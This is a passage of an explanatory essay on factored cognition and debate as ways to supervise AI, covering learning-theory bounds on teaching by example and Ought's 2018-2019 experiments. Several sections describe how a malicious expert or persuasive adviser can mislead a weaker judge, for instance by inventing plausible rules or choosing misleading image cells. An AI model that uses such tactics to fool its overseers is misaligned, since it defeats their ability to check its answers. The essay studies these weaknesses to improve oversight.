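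In his talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller gave another reason for not relying on what workers already know, using the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. You could ask a person, but this fails for languages that none of the workers speak. Splitting language understanding into very small tasks might work for any language, though he thought that finding the right way to split it was substantially harder than the original task. He thought short messages had advantages, such as making the work easier to automate, but expected the best length limit to be at least slightly more generous than in his own examples.

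### Cats, ears and single pixels

Christiano thought that even recognizing a picture could be split into smaller tasks. He had tried a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who was studying debate as a way to supervise AI. Two debaters try to convince a judge about what is in an image. One says "It's a cat because it has pointy ears", then supports this with a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle roughly separate the left ear from the background. The claims keep getting simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Workers could follow the same claims in reverse, starting with pixels, then identifying the ears and finally the cat.

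After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily, and he thought this "pretty strongly suggests" that a tree of workers could classify the image. Three informal rounds can show that someone was able to come up with claims like these for a few pictures, but they give little evidence of how often it would work. Christiano doesn't report the score, but even if the honest debater won all three rounds, a debater with only a 37% chance of winning each round would do the same about one time in 20.

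The choice of animals matters more than the number of rounds, because people can readily say how a cat differs from a dog. One commenter replied that the game works only when the judge can explicitly understand the difference, and proposed using photographs of two people who look alike. Their friends can easily tell them apart but may be unable to say how, so the debaters would have nothing to break down into simpler claims. House style is more like the two faces than the cat and dog, since people may recognize it without being able to explain how.

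OpenAI tried a simpler version of the game in 2018, in which the judge was a program that classified images of handwritten digits and the debaters took turns revealing single pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a later, more careful experiment. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. With four random cells, the judge identified the digit correctly 61% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96% when a single adviser who could see the whole image chose the cells and the researchers trained the judge for this arrangement. With two opposing debaters, accuracy reached at most 92%.

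On harder pictures from another collection, accuracy was 39% with four random cells, a ninth of each picture. With four cells chosen to favour a stronger program's answer, it was 70%, nearly matching the 71% that the stronger program reached with the whole picture.

That is encouraging for anyone who has to fit an example into a short message, but the four cells only helped the judge choose among categories it had already learned from a large set of training images. The cells can also mislead the judge. When the researchers trained the judge only on random cells, a more powerful single adviser made the final answers less accurate in all six sets of images, by 3.1% to 22.8%, because the adviser picked whatever cells would persuade the judge.

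### Knowing when to speak up

In translation and image recognition, the workers at least know which sentence or picture they are working on. In Stuhlmüller's example, a reader halfway through a mathematics textbook also has to recall the right things from earlier chapters, using heuristics built up on many simpler problems. Workers with 15 minutes each could look up a definition if they knew which one they needed. But this reader has learned from experience which of a hundred definitions to think of first, and that may not be written anywhere in the book.

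Steven Byrnes, who writes about the brain and AI, made a similar but broader objection. Byrnes thinks of understanding as a huge number of small routines that are mostly idle, each activating when a situation makes it relevant. A programmer can use the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other routines detect exceptions. One responds to file paths, and another responds to code that draws windows and buttons.

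Byrnes compared this to a team meeting, where you sit quietly until someone suggests an idea that you tried last week without success, and then you speak up. In factored cognition, you present your report and leave, so if the idea comes up an hour later, nobody in the room knows that it failed. Byrnes was "cautiously pessimistic" about getting very far this way.

The same problem would arise with an editor's examples. A worker who once saw the editor reject a joke about soup may have left long before someone else writes a joke about pudding. Storing the rejected joke behind a pointer keeps it available, but somebody has to think of looking for it. The workers could compare every new sentence with every stored case instead of relying on someone to recognize the similarity. This is tedious but possible with 1,000 cases. It would be hopeless with everything a programmer knows about computers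 unless the workers had a good index, and making one requires knowing in advance what might be relevant.

Byrnes was replying to a writer whose series of essays on factored cognition had independently reached similar conclusions. The writer found that working on a difficult problem felt like waiting for the right explanation to appear. People break problems into sub-questions, but at the lowest level they rely on the brain to "spit out explanations". The writer added that the problem might still be solvable, and Byrnes agreed.

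### Going back to the examples

Christiano accepted that workers would lose some of their abilities when a task is divided, and Wei Dai accepted that they could, in principle, imitate a trained translator one calculation at a time. Their central disagreement is over whether workers can, with an acceptable amount of work, use the original examples to rebuild knowledge that nobody can state.

Workers can use the examples only if they still exist. Translators have huge collections of sentences paired with their translations, and Christiano thought that workers could use these much as they would use a database of ordinary sentences. The examples that an editor learned from over ten years at a magazine are harder to recover. The back issues contain the sentences that the editor approved, but probably nobody kept the original versions of most sentences that the editor changed. Workers could ask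 the editor to mark new sentences, but they would get only as many examples as the editor had the patience to mark.

Christiano and Ought had different constraints. Christiano didn't mind if the tree was too large ever to run in full, but he needed the sub-tasks to be about as easy for a machine to learn as the task itself. Ought had to pay human participants for each workspace. A method that needs 1.3 million comparisons to translate one sentence might therefore suit Christiano's purposes but would be impractical in an experiment with people.

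Neither side could settle this by argument. Wei Dai was unsure of the answer and sent the essay to Stuhlmüller, hoping Ought would run experiments.

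## How many examples a receiver needs: results from learning theory

Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed partly about how much work it would take to recover a skill from examples. Learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, gives exact numbers for part of this question. If the receiver knows which concepts are possible, a mathematician can often calculate the fewest examples needed to identify the right one. Two examples are enough for some concepts, while others require every possible case.

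### The smallest teaching set

A concept here is any rule that sorts cases into two groups, such as "awk" and "fine". A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that leaves only one concept, among those the receiver considers, consistent with it. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined the teaching dimension of a class of concepts C as

TD(C) = the maximum, over concepts c in C, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c.

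It is therefore the number of examples that the hardest concept in the class needs. The examples must work for any receiver who picks a concept that fits them. This requirement stops the sender and receiver from cheating, for instance by agreeing beforehand that the seventh sentence on a list stands for the seventh rule.

Suppose 1,000 sentences are ordered from plainest to most ornate, and an editor rejects everything past a certain point. A teacher can convey this threshold with two examples, the most ornate sentence the editor accepts and the plainest one the editor rejects. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of learning a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner needs about 1,000 random examples, or about ten if the learner can choose which cases to ask about. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to give only two.

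An editor who can't state the threshold could still find it by marking the middle sentence, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Among 1,000 sentences, ten marks are enough to find the two on either side of the change. Zhu and colleagues describe this kind of teacher, who knows how the target rule behaves in every case but can't write it down compactly.

If the magazine also rejects sentences that are too plain, the acceptable ones form an interval. Teaching it can take four examples: the sentence at each end of the interval and the sentence just outside each end. An interval that reaches either end of the list needs fewer. Goldman and Kearns proved that with d scales, such as ornateness and length, the number is 2 + 2d, so a rectangle on two scales needs six.

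A checklist also takes fairly few examples to convey. Suppose the magazine accepts a sentence only if it meets all of r requirements, and the receiver has a longer list of requirements that might matter. The editor can send one acceptable sentence that meets only those r requirements, which rules out the rest of the list. The editor then sends r rejected sentences, each failing just one of the r requirements and each a different one, for a total of r + 1 examples.

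A parity rule needs more examples. Suppose sentences have n yes-or-no features, such as whether a sentence contains a joke or whether it contains a parenthesis, and the editor rejects a sentence if it has an odd number of the features in a secret set. The editor can teach this rule with n sentences that have one feature each, because the mark on each sentence shows whether its feature is in the set. Fewer than n examples are not enough, because there are 2ⁿ possible sets and each example rules out at most half of those that remain, so n − 1 examples leave at least two.

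If the marks follow no rule, knowing the mark on one sentence doesn't help predict the others, so the editor has to send all 1,000.

### Fitting the examples into a message

Suppose a worker can read 400 characters, the question takes 100, and each example takes 100 including its mark. The worker then has room for three examples, which is enough for a threshold or a checklist with two requirements, but one too few for an interval. If the new sentence that the worker has to judge isn't already part of the question, it takes the place of one example, and the remaining two are just enough for a threshold.

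Workers can still handle an interval by splitting it into two thresholds. One worker gets the pair of examples at the plain end and decides whether the new sentence is too plain. Another gets the pair at the ornate end and decides whether the sentence is too ornate. A third accepts the sentence if neither of the first two objects. No worker needs to see more than two examples and the new sentence.

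Workers could split a parity rule on 20 features in the same way. Twenty workers would each open one example and report whether its feature is in both the secret set and the new sentence. One more worker would then count the yeses. But somebody has to know what kind of rule it is before dividing the work this way.

### Keeping part of a collection

An editor who has marked 1,000 sentences might ask how few of them a receiver needs to recover all the marks. Littlestone and Warmuth introduced this idea, called sample compression, in 1986. A compressor looks at the whole collection and keeps a few examples, sometimes with a short note. A reconstructor must use only these to produce a rule that marks every sentence in the collection correctly.

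*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates sample compression with a rectangle in the plane. Suppose the editor accepts sentences whose length and ornateness both fall within certain limits. On a chart of length against ornateness, the accepted sentences lie inside a rectangle. The compressor keeps the accepted sentences that are furthest left, right, up and down. This takes four sentences, or fewer if one is furthest in two directions. The reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle that contains them. This rectangle includes every accepted sentence, and it includes no rejected ones because it lies inside the editor's rectangle.

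Teaching a rectangle takes six examples because the receiver may choose any rectangle that fits. Here four are enough because both sides have agreed to use the smallest rectangle that fits, and that rectangle only has to be right about the sentences in the collection. The compressor needs only the marks and the two measurements, not the editor's limits, so this method is promising for knowledge that the editor can't state.

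| Kind of rule | Examples to teach it | Characters, at 100 per example | Examples to keep from a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2 | 200 | 1 |
| Interval | 4 | 400 | 2 |
| Rectangle on two scales | 6 | 600 | 4 |
| Parity on 20 features | 20 | 2,000 | up to 20 |
| No structure, 1,000 sentences | 1,000 | 100,000 | up to 500 |

In the last row, the compressor keeps only the sentences with the rarer mark and adds a note that the rest have the other one. This is enough to recover the collection, but it doesn't help with a new sentence.

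When there is some structure, a rule rebuilt from a few examples will probably work on new cases too, as Littlestone and Warmuth proved. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, give a version of the result with explicit numbers. If a scheme keeps k examples and needs no note, the error rate on new cases is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the collection contains at least

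8 × (k log₂(2/ε) + log₂(1/δ)) / ε

random cases. For the rectangle, k is 4. A collection of 705 marked sentences is then enough to be 95% sure that the four kept sentences lead to the right mark at least 80% of the time. This holds for any mix of sentences, provided the new ones come from the same source, so the usual result should be better.

The number of examples to keep depends on how complex the possible rules are. The standard measure of this complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in a class can accept or reject in every possible combination. For intervals it is 2, because intervals can produce every combination for any two sentences, but no interval can accept the first and third of three sentences and reject the second.

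Moran and Yehudayoff proved that every class with VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size is at most exponential in d and doesn't depend on the size of the collection. Earlier general schemes had to keep more examples as the collection grew. Their proof uses voting:

1. However you weight the sentences by importance, some small group of them is enough for an agreed learning method to produce a rule that gets at least two thirds of the weight right.
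2. By a theorem from game theory, there is then a mixture of such rules in which at least two thirds are right about each individual sentence.
3. A limited number of rules from this mixture still gets every sentence right by majority vote, so the compressor only has to keep the groups that produced them.

Workers could imitate this if each person studied one small group of examples and voted on the new sentence. But they would all need to use the agreed learning method, and the number of voters could be very large.

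Cai and colleagues improved the exponential bound in November 2026, proving that a short note and a number of examples proportional to d² log² d are enough. An AI system running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof on its own. Floyd and Warmuth conjectured in 1995 that a number proportional to d would be enough. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) reports that this conjecture was still open at the end of November. The bound couldn't be much lower than the conjectured one, because some classes need at least d examples.

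These general theorems describe how fast the number of kept examples grows, and they don't help with a collection of 1,000 sentences. Thresholds, for example, have a VC dimension (d) of 1 and need only one kept example, but the constants in the proof by Cai and colleagues allow for about two billion when d is 1.

### Passing on notes without the examples

A compressor can look through the whole collection before choosing. If workers instead see the examples one at a time, and each can leave only a note for the next, learning can become practically impossible. Raz (2016) proved this in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* for the case where the editor's rule is a parity rule on n features and each example is a random combination of features with its mark. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory then needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n.

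One way to learn a parity rule is to store about n examples and solve them like simultaneous equations, which takes roughly n² bits of memory. Another is to test one possible secret set after another, which takes little more than n bits but exponentially many examples. Raz showed that no method can learn the rule with both a small memory and a reasonable number of examples.

Raz models the learner as a series of memory states, each depending only on the previous state and the current example, which also describes workers who pass on notes. The theorem holds however cleverly the workers choose what to write. The core of the proof is that random examples have only a tiny chance, about 2^(−cn²) for some positive constant c, of leading to any particular note that reveals a lot about the secret set. When notes are short, there are too few possible notes for these chances to add up to a large one.

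The bound starts to apply at a size that fits in a 400-character workspace. Suppose workers write everything in 0s and 1s and pass on a 300-character note. With 87 features, an example and its mark take 88 characters, so a worker can read the note and a new example together. But n²/25 is about 303 bits, slightly more than the note holds. A person who could store everything would probably need fewer than 100 examples. Someone testing one possible secret set at a time would have about 1.5 × 10²⁶ sets to go through. The theorem doesn't give the exact number of examples the workers would need, so 87 features only marks where the difficulty could begin.

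Parity is unusually hard for people who take notes, because counting rejections for each feature doesn't help them. If the secret set has at least two features, the editor rejects half the sentences with a parenthesis and half of those without. An editor who dislikes parentheses would reject more of the sentences that have them, and a worker could keep a running count for each of 20 features in one short note. House style is probably closer to such a preference than to parity, though researchers have proved similar memory bounds for other rules, including decision trees.

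The bound doesn't apply to workers who can reopen stored examples. Raz assumes that a learner can always get a new example as good as the last one but can return to an old one only if it kept that example in memory. Pointers remove this restriction. A worker could open two of the equations, which together take 176 characters, combine them and store the result behind a new pointer. With 87 features, solving the equations takes at most about 7,500 of these combinations, plus the work of choosing which equations to combine.

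Reading the examples again from start to finish may not be enough. In *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning*, Lyu, Tal and colleagues (2023) proved that a learner who goes through the same examples in the same order a fixed number of times still needs either memory proportional to n² or exponentially many examples. The constants are so extreme that the result applies only to enormous n. They also found a method whose memory requirement falls slowly as the number of passes increases. Workers gain much more from choosing which example to open next or from storing partial results.

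### When the receiver considers other concepts

All these calculations depend on the sender and receiver agreeing on which concepts are possible. The two examples of ornateness work only if the receiver is sure the rule is a threshold. A receiver who thought it might be an interval wouldn't know whether the plainest sentences were acceptable.

Goldman and Kearns found cases where no number of carefully chosen examples is a good substitute for this agreement. Suppose a magazine accepts any sentence that satisfies at least one of several checklists. The editor can use examples to show that another checklist exists, but can't easily show that there are no more, so the receiver needs to know beforehand how many checklists there are.

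Adding even one possibility can greatly increase the number of examples a receiver needs. If the receiver knows that exactly one of 1,000 sentences contains a factual error, the editor can identify it with one example. If the receiver thinks there might be no error, and there isn't one, the editor has to send all 1,000 sentences marked as correct. They could avoid this by agreeing that an empty message means "no errors", but then the receiver would be relying on the agreement instead of on examples.

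Sample compression relies even more heavily on agreement. In the scheme that Cai and colleagues describe, the compressor and reconstructor both have the complete list of possible concepts, in the same order, before they see any examples. This shared list doesn't count towards the length of the message. For a task such as learning a magazine's house style, nobody has a complete list of the possible styles.

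Tone has the same problem. Suppose an editor accepts "We regret the delay" and rejects "Sorry about the wait!" One worker might conclude that the magazine avoids exclamation marks, another that it never says "sorry", and a third that it wants to sound formal. The editor could add "We are sorry about the delay" to separate some of these interpretations. But choosing a small teaching set means ruling out the wrong concepts, and the editor can't deliberately rule out a concept they haven't thought of.

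Some evidence suggests that people differ in this way even over ordinary words. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Workers would make the same kind of comparison in the tournament among stored sentences. People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but average agreement between different people was only 50%. The researchers estimated that at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of a common noun's meaning exist in the population.

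They tested only animals and American politicians, so the results don't show how much people differ over style or tone. But participants also expected more people to agree with them than actually did. An editor who makes the same mistake about tone could send the two apologies without realizing that the workers needed a third.

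## Ought's exploratory sessions with short messages, 2018 to 2019

The theorems about teaching sets assume a sender who picks the best examples and a receiver who never misses what follows from them. Ought's first trials with groups of people were much less idealized. Ought called its 2018 sessions exploratory because they were meant to improve its methods and were not "aimed at providing substantial evidence for or against" factored cognition. A game it ran in 2019 had no control group, such as people who answered the same questions using longer messages.

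Trials like these can show that something is possible, since one solved problem is enough, and they can expose practical difficulties. But when a group fails, nobody can tell whether the short messages, the question, the software or the players' inexperience caused it. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2022, staff recalled that after a failure they couldn't easily tell whether they should have simplified the task or whether splitting up the work just didn't solve the problem. Their findings seemed brittle and depended heavily on the task they had picked.

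The experiments also changed a lot from week to week. Stuhlmüller explained that Ought wanted good feedback on the set-up, and that it would have been a mistake to stop at any point and run one version on a larger scale. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but it means the sessions can't be treated as one large experiment.

### Reading questions in 90 seconds

Ought (2018) had planned to start more simply, with about five people using Mosaic while a human manager handed out the questions. This would have given evidence, with little effort, of how much harder it is to split a question among people who are truly isolated than to have one person work through the whole tree. The manager's job turned out harder than expected, so the group sessions had to wait until Mosaic could schedule the work automatically.

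In the last two months of 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that works on AI safety) and similar organisations. Together, the participants spent about 50 hours, including some time discussing how the sessions had gone. Six of the sessions used SAT reading questions. In every session except the last, participants had a time limit, generally 90 seconds per workspace, and could pass part of their time budget to any sub-question they asked.

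Ought found that a question which takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or about twelve times as long. The groups solved only a few of the problems they attempted, but Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. This is believable given how little time they had. The second session had five questions, so 7 to 10 people working for an hour could give each question at most 84 to 120 minutes of combined work. That was barely enough, even without discussion, if Ought's one to two hours means combined work, and far too little if it means elapsed time.

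The twelvefold slowdown includes the time people spent learning the software, working out what a stranger's question meant and deciding how to split it, so it doesn't measure how much short messages alone slowed them down. Ought was confident that the participants could learn to solve SAT questions reliably, but thought the sessions probably hadn't reached the hardest part of factored cognition.

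Participants may also have been less isolated than the design suggests. At 90 seconds per workspace, a person could complete 40 in an hour. The scheduler spread the work evenly across the main questions, so with five trees, a person might see eight pieces of each one, or four if discussion took up half the hour. By the fourth piece, an attentive reader could have a fair idea of what the passage was about. This would help the group, but the person would be relying on memory instead of messages. The scheduler ensured that sub-questions were finished before the questions that depended on them, but Ought does not say that it kept people away from trees they had already seen.

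### From seconds to characters

Ought came to prefer character limits to time limits, and Zak Miller built character limits into Mosaic. Only the latest of the seven sessions had no time limits, so at most one could have tested a character limit on its own. The other six mainly show what happens when people hurry. At 250 words a minute, a person reads about 375 words in 90 seconds, so a 400-character limit would also have cut what workers could read to roughly a fifth.

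In early internal trials, Ought asked participants to hold back, for instance by not opening too many pointers or not using all their time. It later dropped these rules to make participation simpler, and let participants do anything Mosaic allowed. This is probably an improvement for people working from stored examples, because a conscientious worker who has to guess how many pointers are too many might leave the crucial example unopened. A character limit also restricts how much workers can open, but they can see the limit.

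Even without the old rules, participants had to agree on some habits, such as whether to hand back the time left for their part of the tree if they couldn't use it well. They proposed answers to questions like this but did not yet follow them consistently.

Participants discussed each session in a chat. Ought kept summaries of their feedback and a growing list of strategies for splitting questions. The lessons in its update are about timing, software, teams and shared habits. They don't cover whether examples helped or what people lost when they summarised a passage for someone else. Only the old rule against opening too many pointers bears directly on reading stored content.

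### Participants who knew everything

Because the trees took so long to finish, Ought added participants it called oracles, who had unlimited time and all the background information. Oracles answered the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether splitting could work, so that everyone else could concentrate on the more interesting ones.

Suppose a passage is from a memoir, and the main question is whether the narrator resents her brother. One participant asks where the brother sits at dinner. Another asks whether the narrator is being sarcastic when she writes "Of course he took the good chair." An oracle could answer the first question, because anyone could look up the answer. The second is worth leaving to the group, because the answer depends on how the narrator writes in the rest of the passage.

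If the oracle also answered the second question, the tree would finish sooner, but only because someone who had read the whole passage had made the difficult judgement. Similarly, an editor acting as an oracle could correctly mark sentences "awk" every time, and the other workers would still not know the house style. Oracles save time, but depending on which questions they answer, they can also hide the problem of passing on knowledge based on examples.

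Choosing those questions led Ought towards its 2019 design. Ought reasoned that if oracles could replace most of a tree, an opponent could choose which parts to examine in full, and would win by finding a case where splitting a question failed. This setup was already close to a contest over which of two answers was better.

### Handing over working code

In Relay, participants worked on each Project Euler problem in a chain of ten-minute turns rather than a tree. According to Ought, 98 people signed up and spent about 47 hours on 281 attempts at 40 problems, four of which they solved.

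Each problem received an average of seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the problems had fewer than five attempts. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many relays therefore stopped when a lone programmer might not have finished either, so four out of 40 is a poor estimate of how often the method works.

Of these trials, Relay came closest to letting people show each other things. Players left notes, and they left code that the next person could run. Project Euler's problem 62 illustrates how the code helps. The task is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes, and the problem statement gives 41,063,625 as the answer for three arrangements. A player who inherits a program for this problem can set it to look for three and check that it finds that number, even if they don't understand the method and the previous player never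 explained it.

Ought listed tests of this general kind among three strategies that seemed to help. The second was to spend part of a turn preparing for the next player, for instance by restating the problem more simply. The third was to keep a list of tasks, marking which were good next steps and which were still too vague. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

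Players who handed over whole code also passed on its mistakes. The longest relay, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players. One line incorrectly set the first digit in the program's record of the digits, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. One bad line in a long program is hard to find in ten minutes, especially if you don't know it's there. Testing a small case with a known answer might have shown much earlier that something was wrong.

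Long notes also slowed players down. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. On a few problems, reading the document took the entire turn. The ten-minute turns effectively limited how much of the notes anyone could use. This player made the most progress when the notes set out a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began marking their notes with square brackets and strikethroughs to show others what to read and what to skip.

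A critic of factored cognition heard a harsher account second-hand. In this version, people kept repeating each other's work until one person, usually the same one, ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If this is accurate, some of the four successes may be due to one strong programmer rather than to anything players passed on. The failures are just as hard to interpret because, as Ought acknowledged, skill at these problems varied widely and some participants couldn't have solved them even without the relay. The results therefore don't show whether notes and code are a good way to pass on what someone knows.

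The programmer who invented the game had guessed that building the visible part of a web app might take less than twice as long in ten-minute turns, but much longer if the previous programmer had a very different style. The inventor also guessed that translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools would probably be impossible, however many people took a turn. People learn style and idiom largely from examples, so either task would have come closer to testing that kind of knowledge than the mathematical puzzles Ought used.

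### Judging a record review from 650 characters

In 2019 Ought turned to contests between experts. To imitate a situation in which the experts know far more than the person asking, Ought kept the judge from reading the source. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk Ought gave that June, uses the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from wood pulp and ice. The experts read an encyclopedia article about the project. The judge, who has never heard of it, has to decide whether it could have worked.

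The main game used album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork. The judge had 650 characters, roughly 115 words, and could ask up to six questions before choosing between the honest expert's answer and the malicious expert's. Each question began a new contest: both experts answered it, and a different judge chose between their answers. That judge could also ask questions, so a line of questioning ended only when a judge chose without asking any.

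Suppose the honest expert says the reviewer found an album flawed but worth hearing. The malicious expert says the reviewer was disappointed, and quotes "It is a mess". The judge asks whether the reviewer means this as a complaint. A second judge, who must settle this, asks what comes next in the review, and the honest expert supplies "and I have played it every day for a month." Nobody could lie about a quotation or its position in the text, so the second judge can rely on these words without reading the rest.

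Ought gave an extreme example of how large the trees could grow. After more than two months, 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments and 42 sub-questions without answering the main question. Ought does not give the shape of this tree, but two levels are enough to produce 42 sub-questions if every judge asks six (6 + 36). Each sub-question needs an honest answer, a malicious answer and a judge, so an average of between four and five assignments per sub-question is unsurprising. Participants took turns whenever they had time, so much of the two months was probably spent waiting.

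Ought responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agreed to follow a single path down the tree, and each accepted the other's answers everywhere else. This should work well if the dispute comes down to one false statement, since the honest expert can steer towards it. It is less suited to disputes about an overall impression. If a reviewer's affection for an album shows only in twenty small turns of phrase, no single branch covers them all, and the malicious expert can truthfully say on any branch that one phrase proves very little.

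A judge could also let the malicious expert win through an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a question. Ought therefore began looking into giving the same task to several people and having them vote. By October 2019, Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer, even to questions about album reviews.

### Four ways to question an expert

Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win. Participants did invent some interesting tactics, but many of them fitted the rules of this game and the habits of Pitchfork reviews too closely to be useful elsewhere. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies full-time for a while, preferably with a background in probability and logic. It described four of the strategies that people had suggested so far:

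| Strategy | Proposed by | What the judge asks the experts to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claim Validation | Erol Can Akbaba | Support each separate claim in an answer with evidence, and argue about whose evidence is better |
| Malicious Credences | Liam Donovan | Say how probable it is that each answer is the better one, which parts may mislead, and what evidence would help the judge most |
| What procedure should I use? | Paul Christiano and William Saunders | Give a procedure for choosing between the answers, which the judge then follows |
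| Factored Justification, or Factored Explanation | William Saunders; Mati Roy | Write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format before anyone checks it |

Ought thought none of these was sufficient but all were worth developing. The last resembles Ought's film-review experiment, in which participants checked single steps of prepared arguments.

None of the four strategies was designed for knowledge that an expert can't explain, and some would work better for it than others. Claim Validation and Factored Justification both require experts to give reasons. Suppose an honest editor says that the magazine would reject "The soup, it must be said, was cold", and a malicious one says that it would print it. The honest editor can only say that the sentence sounds wrong, while the malicious one can invent a rule, such as "We print anything that is grammatical and under ten words",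 so the judge may well prefer the malicious editor.

Quotations offer some protection here. If the honest editor can quote a short, grammatical sentence that the magazine rejected, the judge can tell that the rule is false by reading only that sentence. But the malicious editor can then propose a slightly different rule, and refuting one rule after another doesn't show that the honest editor is right.

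Christiano and Saunders's strategy would let the editor avoid giving reasons. The editor could tell the judge to run the tournament among stored sentences, though the judge would still need to know what counts as similar. Donovan's strategy is closest to teaching by example, because it involves asking the experts which evidence would help most. To answer well, the editor has to guess what the judge misunderstands, and choosing a small teaching set is hard for the same reason.

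Ought intended to widen the gap between judges and experts. After short articles, the experts would have access to whole books, then to everything they could find through Google. Eventually they would be specialists, fluent in ideas that Ought thought no judge could learn in a meaningful amount of time. Such specialists would have learned much of what they know from cases, so that stage could have tested whether short messages can convey this kind of knowledge. Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, while they still used short texts.

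### Teams that stay together

Early internal trials convinced Ought that it needed mostly the same participants to keep coming back, so that they could become skilled at splitting questions and improve their strategies together. Relay had a larger pool of players and fewer who returned, which Ought thought caused several of Relay's problems. Players who didn't know each other couldn't be confident that the code they inherited was sound. They also had to learn to make a small contribution and leave the next player in a better position, rather than solve as much as possible in their own turn.

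That last piece of advice fits easily into a short message, but players tended to need several attempts before they got a feel for it. To split a problem well, a player has to judge how much a stranger needs to know and which job they can finish in ten minutes, and people seem to learn this partly by seeing what goes wrong. One can reasonably infer from Ought's remarks that lasting teams retained some knowledge from practice that their messages did not contain, but Ought did not test this.

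Regular participants may have done better for other reasons. They may have trusted each other more, or agreed on conventions that they could have written down for newcomers. People who did badly may also have stopped coming, leaving regulars who were better from the start. Ought could have distinguished between some of these explanations by giving newcomers the list of strategies that the regulars had built up. If the newcomers had quickly done as well as the regulars, the list would have contained most of what they needed.

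When a team stays together, a message limit still restricts each person to one small workspace at a time, but they also remember many earlier ones. If a participant saw 40 workspaces an hour, each containing a different one of the editor's 1,000 marked sentences, they would see all of them in 25 hours. By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 people working over 150 hours a week in total, or about two and a half hours each. At that pace, a regular participant could read all 1,000 sentences in ten weeks without receiving a long message.

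## Experiments in judging a text from short extracts

Ought had no reliable figure for how often the judges in its record-review game picked the honest answer, but in its next published experiment it recorded how often judges were right. William Saunders and four colleagues at Ought tested whether people who each saw a single step of an argument about a film review could together tell a sound argument from a bad one. The results, published in January 2020, are the closest Ought came to measuring what short extracts fail to convey.

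The judges in this experiment didn't have the review itself, but nobody had to learn a new concept from examples. Still, a reviewer's attitude often comes across through many small signs, none of them conclusive, and an editor's sense of house style depends on similar signs. The experiment therefore gives some idea of what happens to such signs when people have to send them a few lines at a time.

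### One step per judge

In each trial, an expert read the whole of a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. An example claim is "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations."

The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false. Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, the expert supported the claim with quotations from the review. At depth 2, the expert supported it with several subclaims, each backed by quotations. For the claim about gender relations, a subclaim might be that the reviewer admires how the heroine runs her business. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals in the form of further quotations, meant to show that a step didn't hold or that the first expert had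 taken a line out of context.

A judge at depth 1 read up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and up to 200 of rebuttal, then said how likely the claim was to be true. At depth 2, some judges did the same for a single subclaim. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true. No judge saw the review or the rest of the argument. This is the main difference from debate as Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues proposed it, where the judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

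At least four people judged each step, and Ought combined their answers using a percentile and a threshold. The percentile determined whether the most doubtful judges or the typical ones counted, and the resulting number had to exceed the threshold. A claim passed only if all its steps passed. This suited Ought, which cared most about not accepting false claims, but it also made true claims more likely to be rejected. If each step of a sound argument had a 90% chance of passing, an argument with four steps would pass only about 66% of the time.

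The experts built 51 arguments. The analysis covers the 49 that had enough judgements, of which 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgements, more than half of them at depth 2, where the 49 arguments had a total of 207 steps.

### Scores that depend on the settings

Without any evidence, the judges were guessing. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they were right about 20 of the 51 claims. Coin tosses would give a score that low or lower about 8% of the time. The judges couldn't guess the answers from what they already knew about films, so any success at depths 1 and 2 came from the arguments.

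Besides overall accuracy, Ought reported precision (the share of accepted claims that are true) and recall (the share of true claims that the judges accept). After seeing the data, Ought chose the settings for each depth that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%. Precision was then 0.82 and recall 0.36 at depth 1, and precision was 0.91 and recall 0.42 at depth 2. Even with these settings, the judges rejected more than half of the true claims at both depths.

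The results at depths 1 and 2 were very close. Judges accepted nine true claims and two false ones at depth 1, and ten true claims and one false one at depth 2. Ought did not conclude that the depths differed. The comparison is also not exact, because judges who weighed subclaims at depth 2 could read up to 600 characters instead of 400, although some of these were standard wording. The published counts also add up to 51 arguments for depths 0 and 1, but 49 for depth 2.

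Choosing settings afterwards can make guesswork look good. At depth 0, where the judges had nothing to go on, the best settings gave a perfect precision of 1.0, because the judges accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. Other settings give a much less flattering picture of depth 2:

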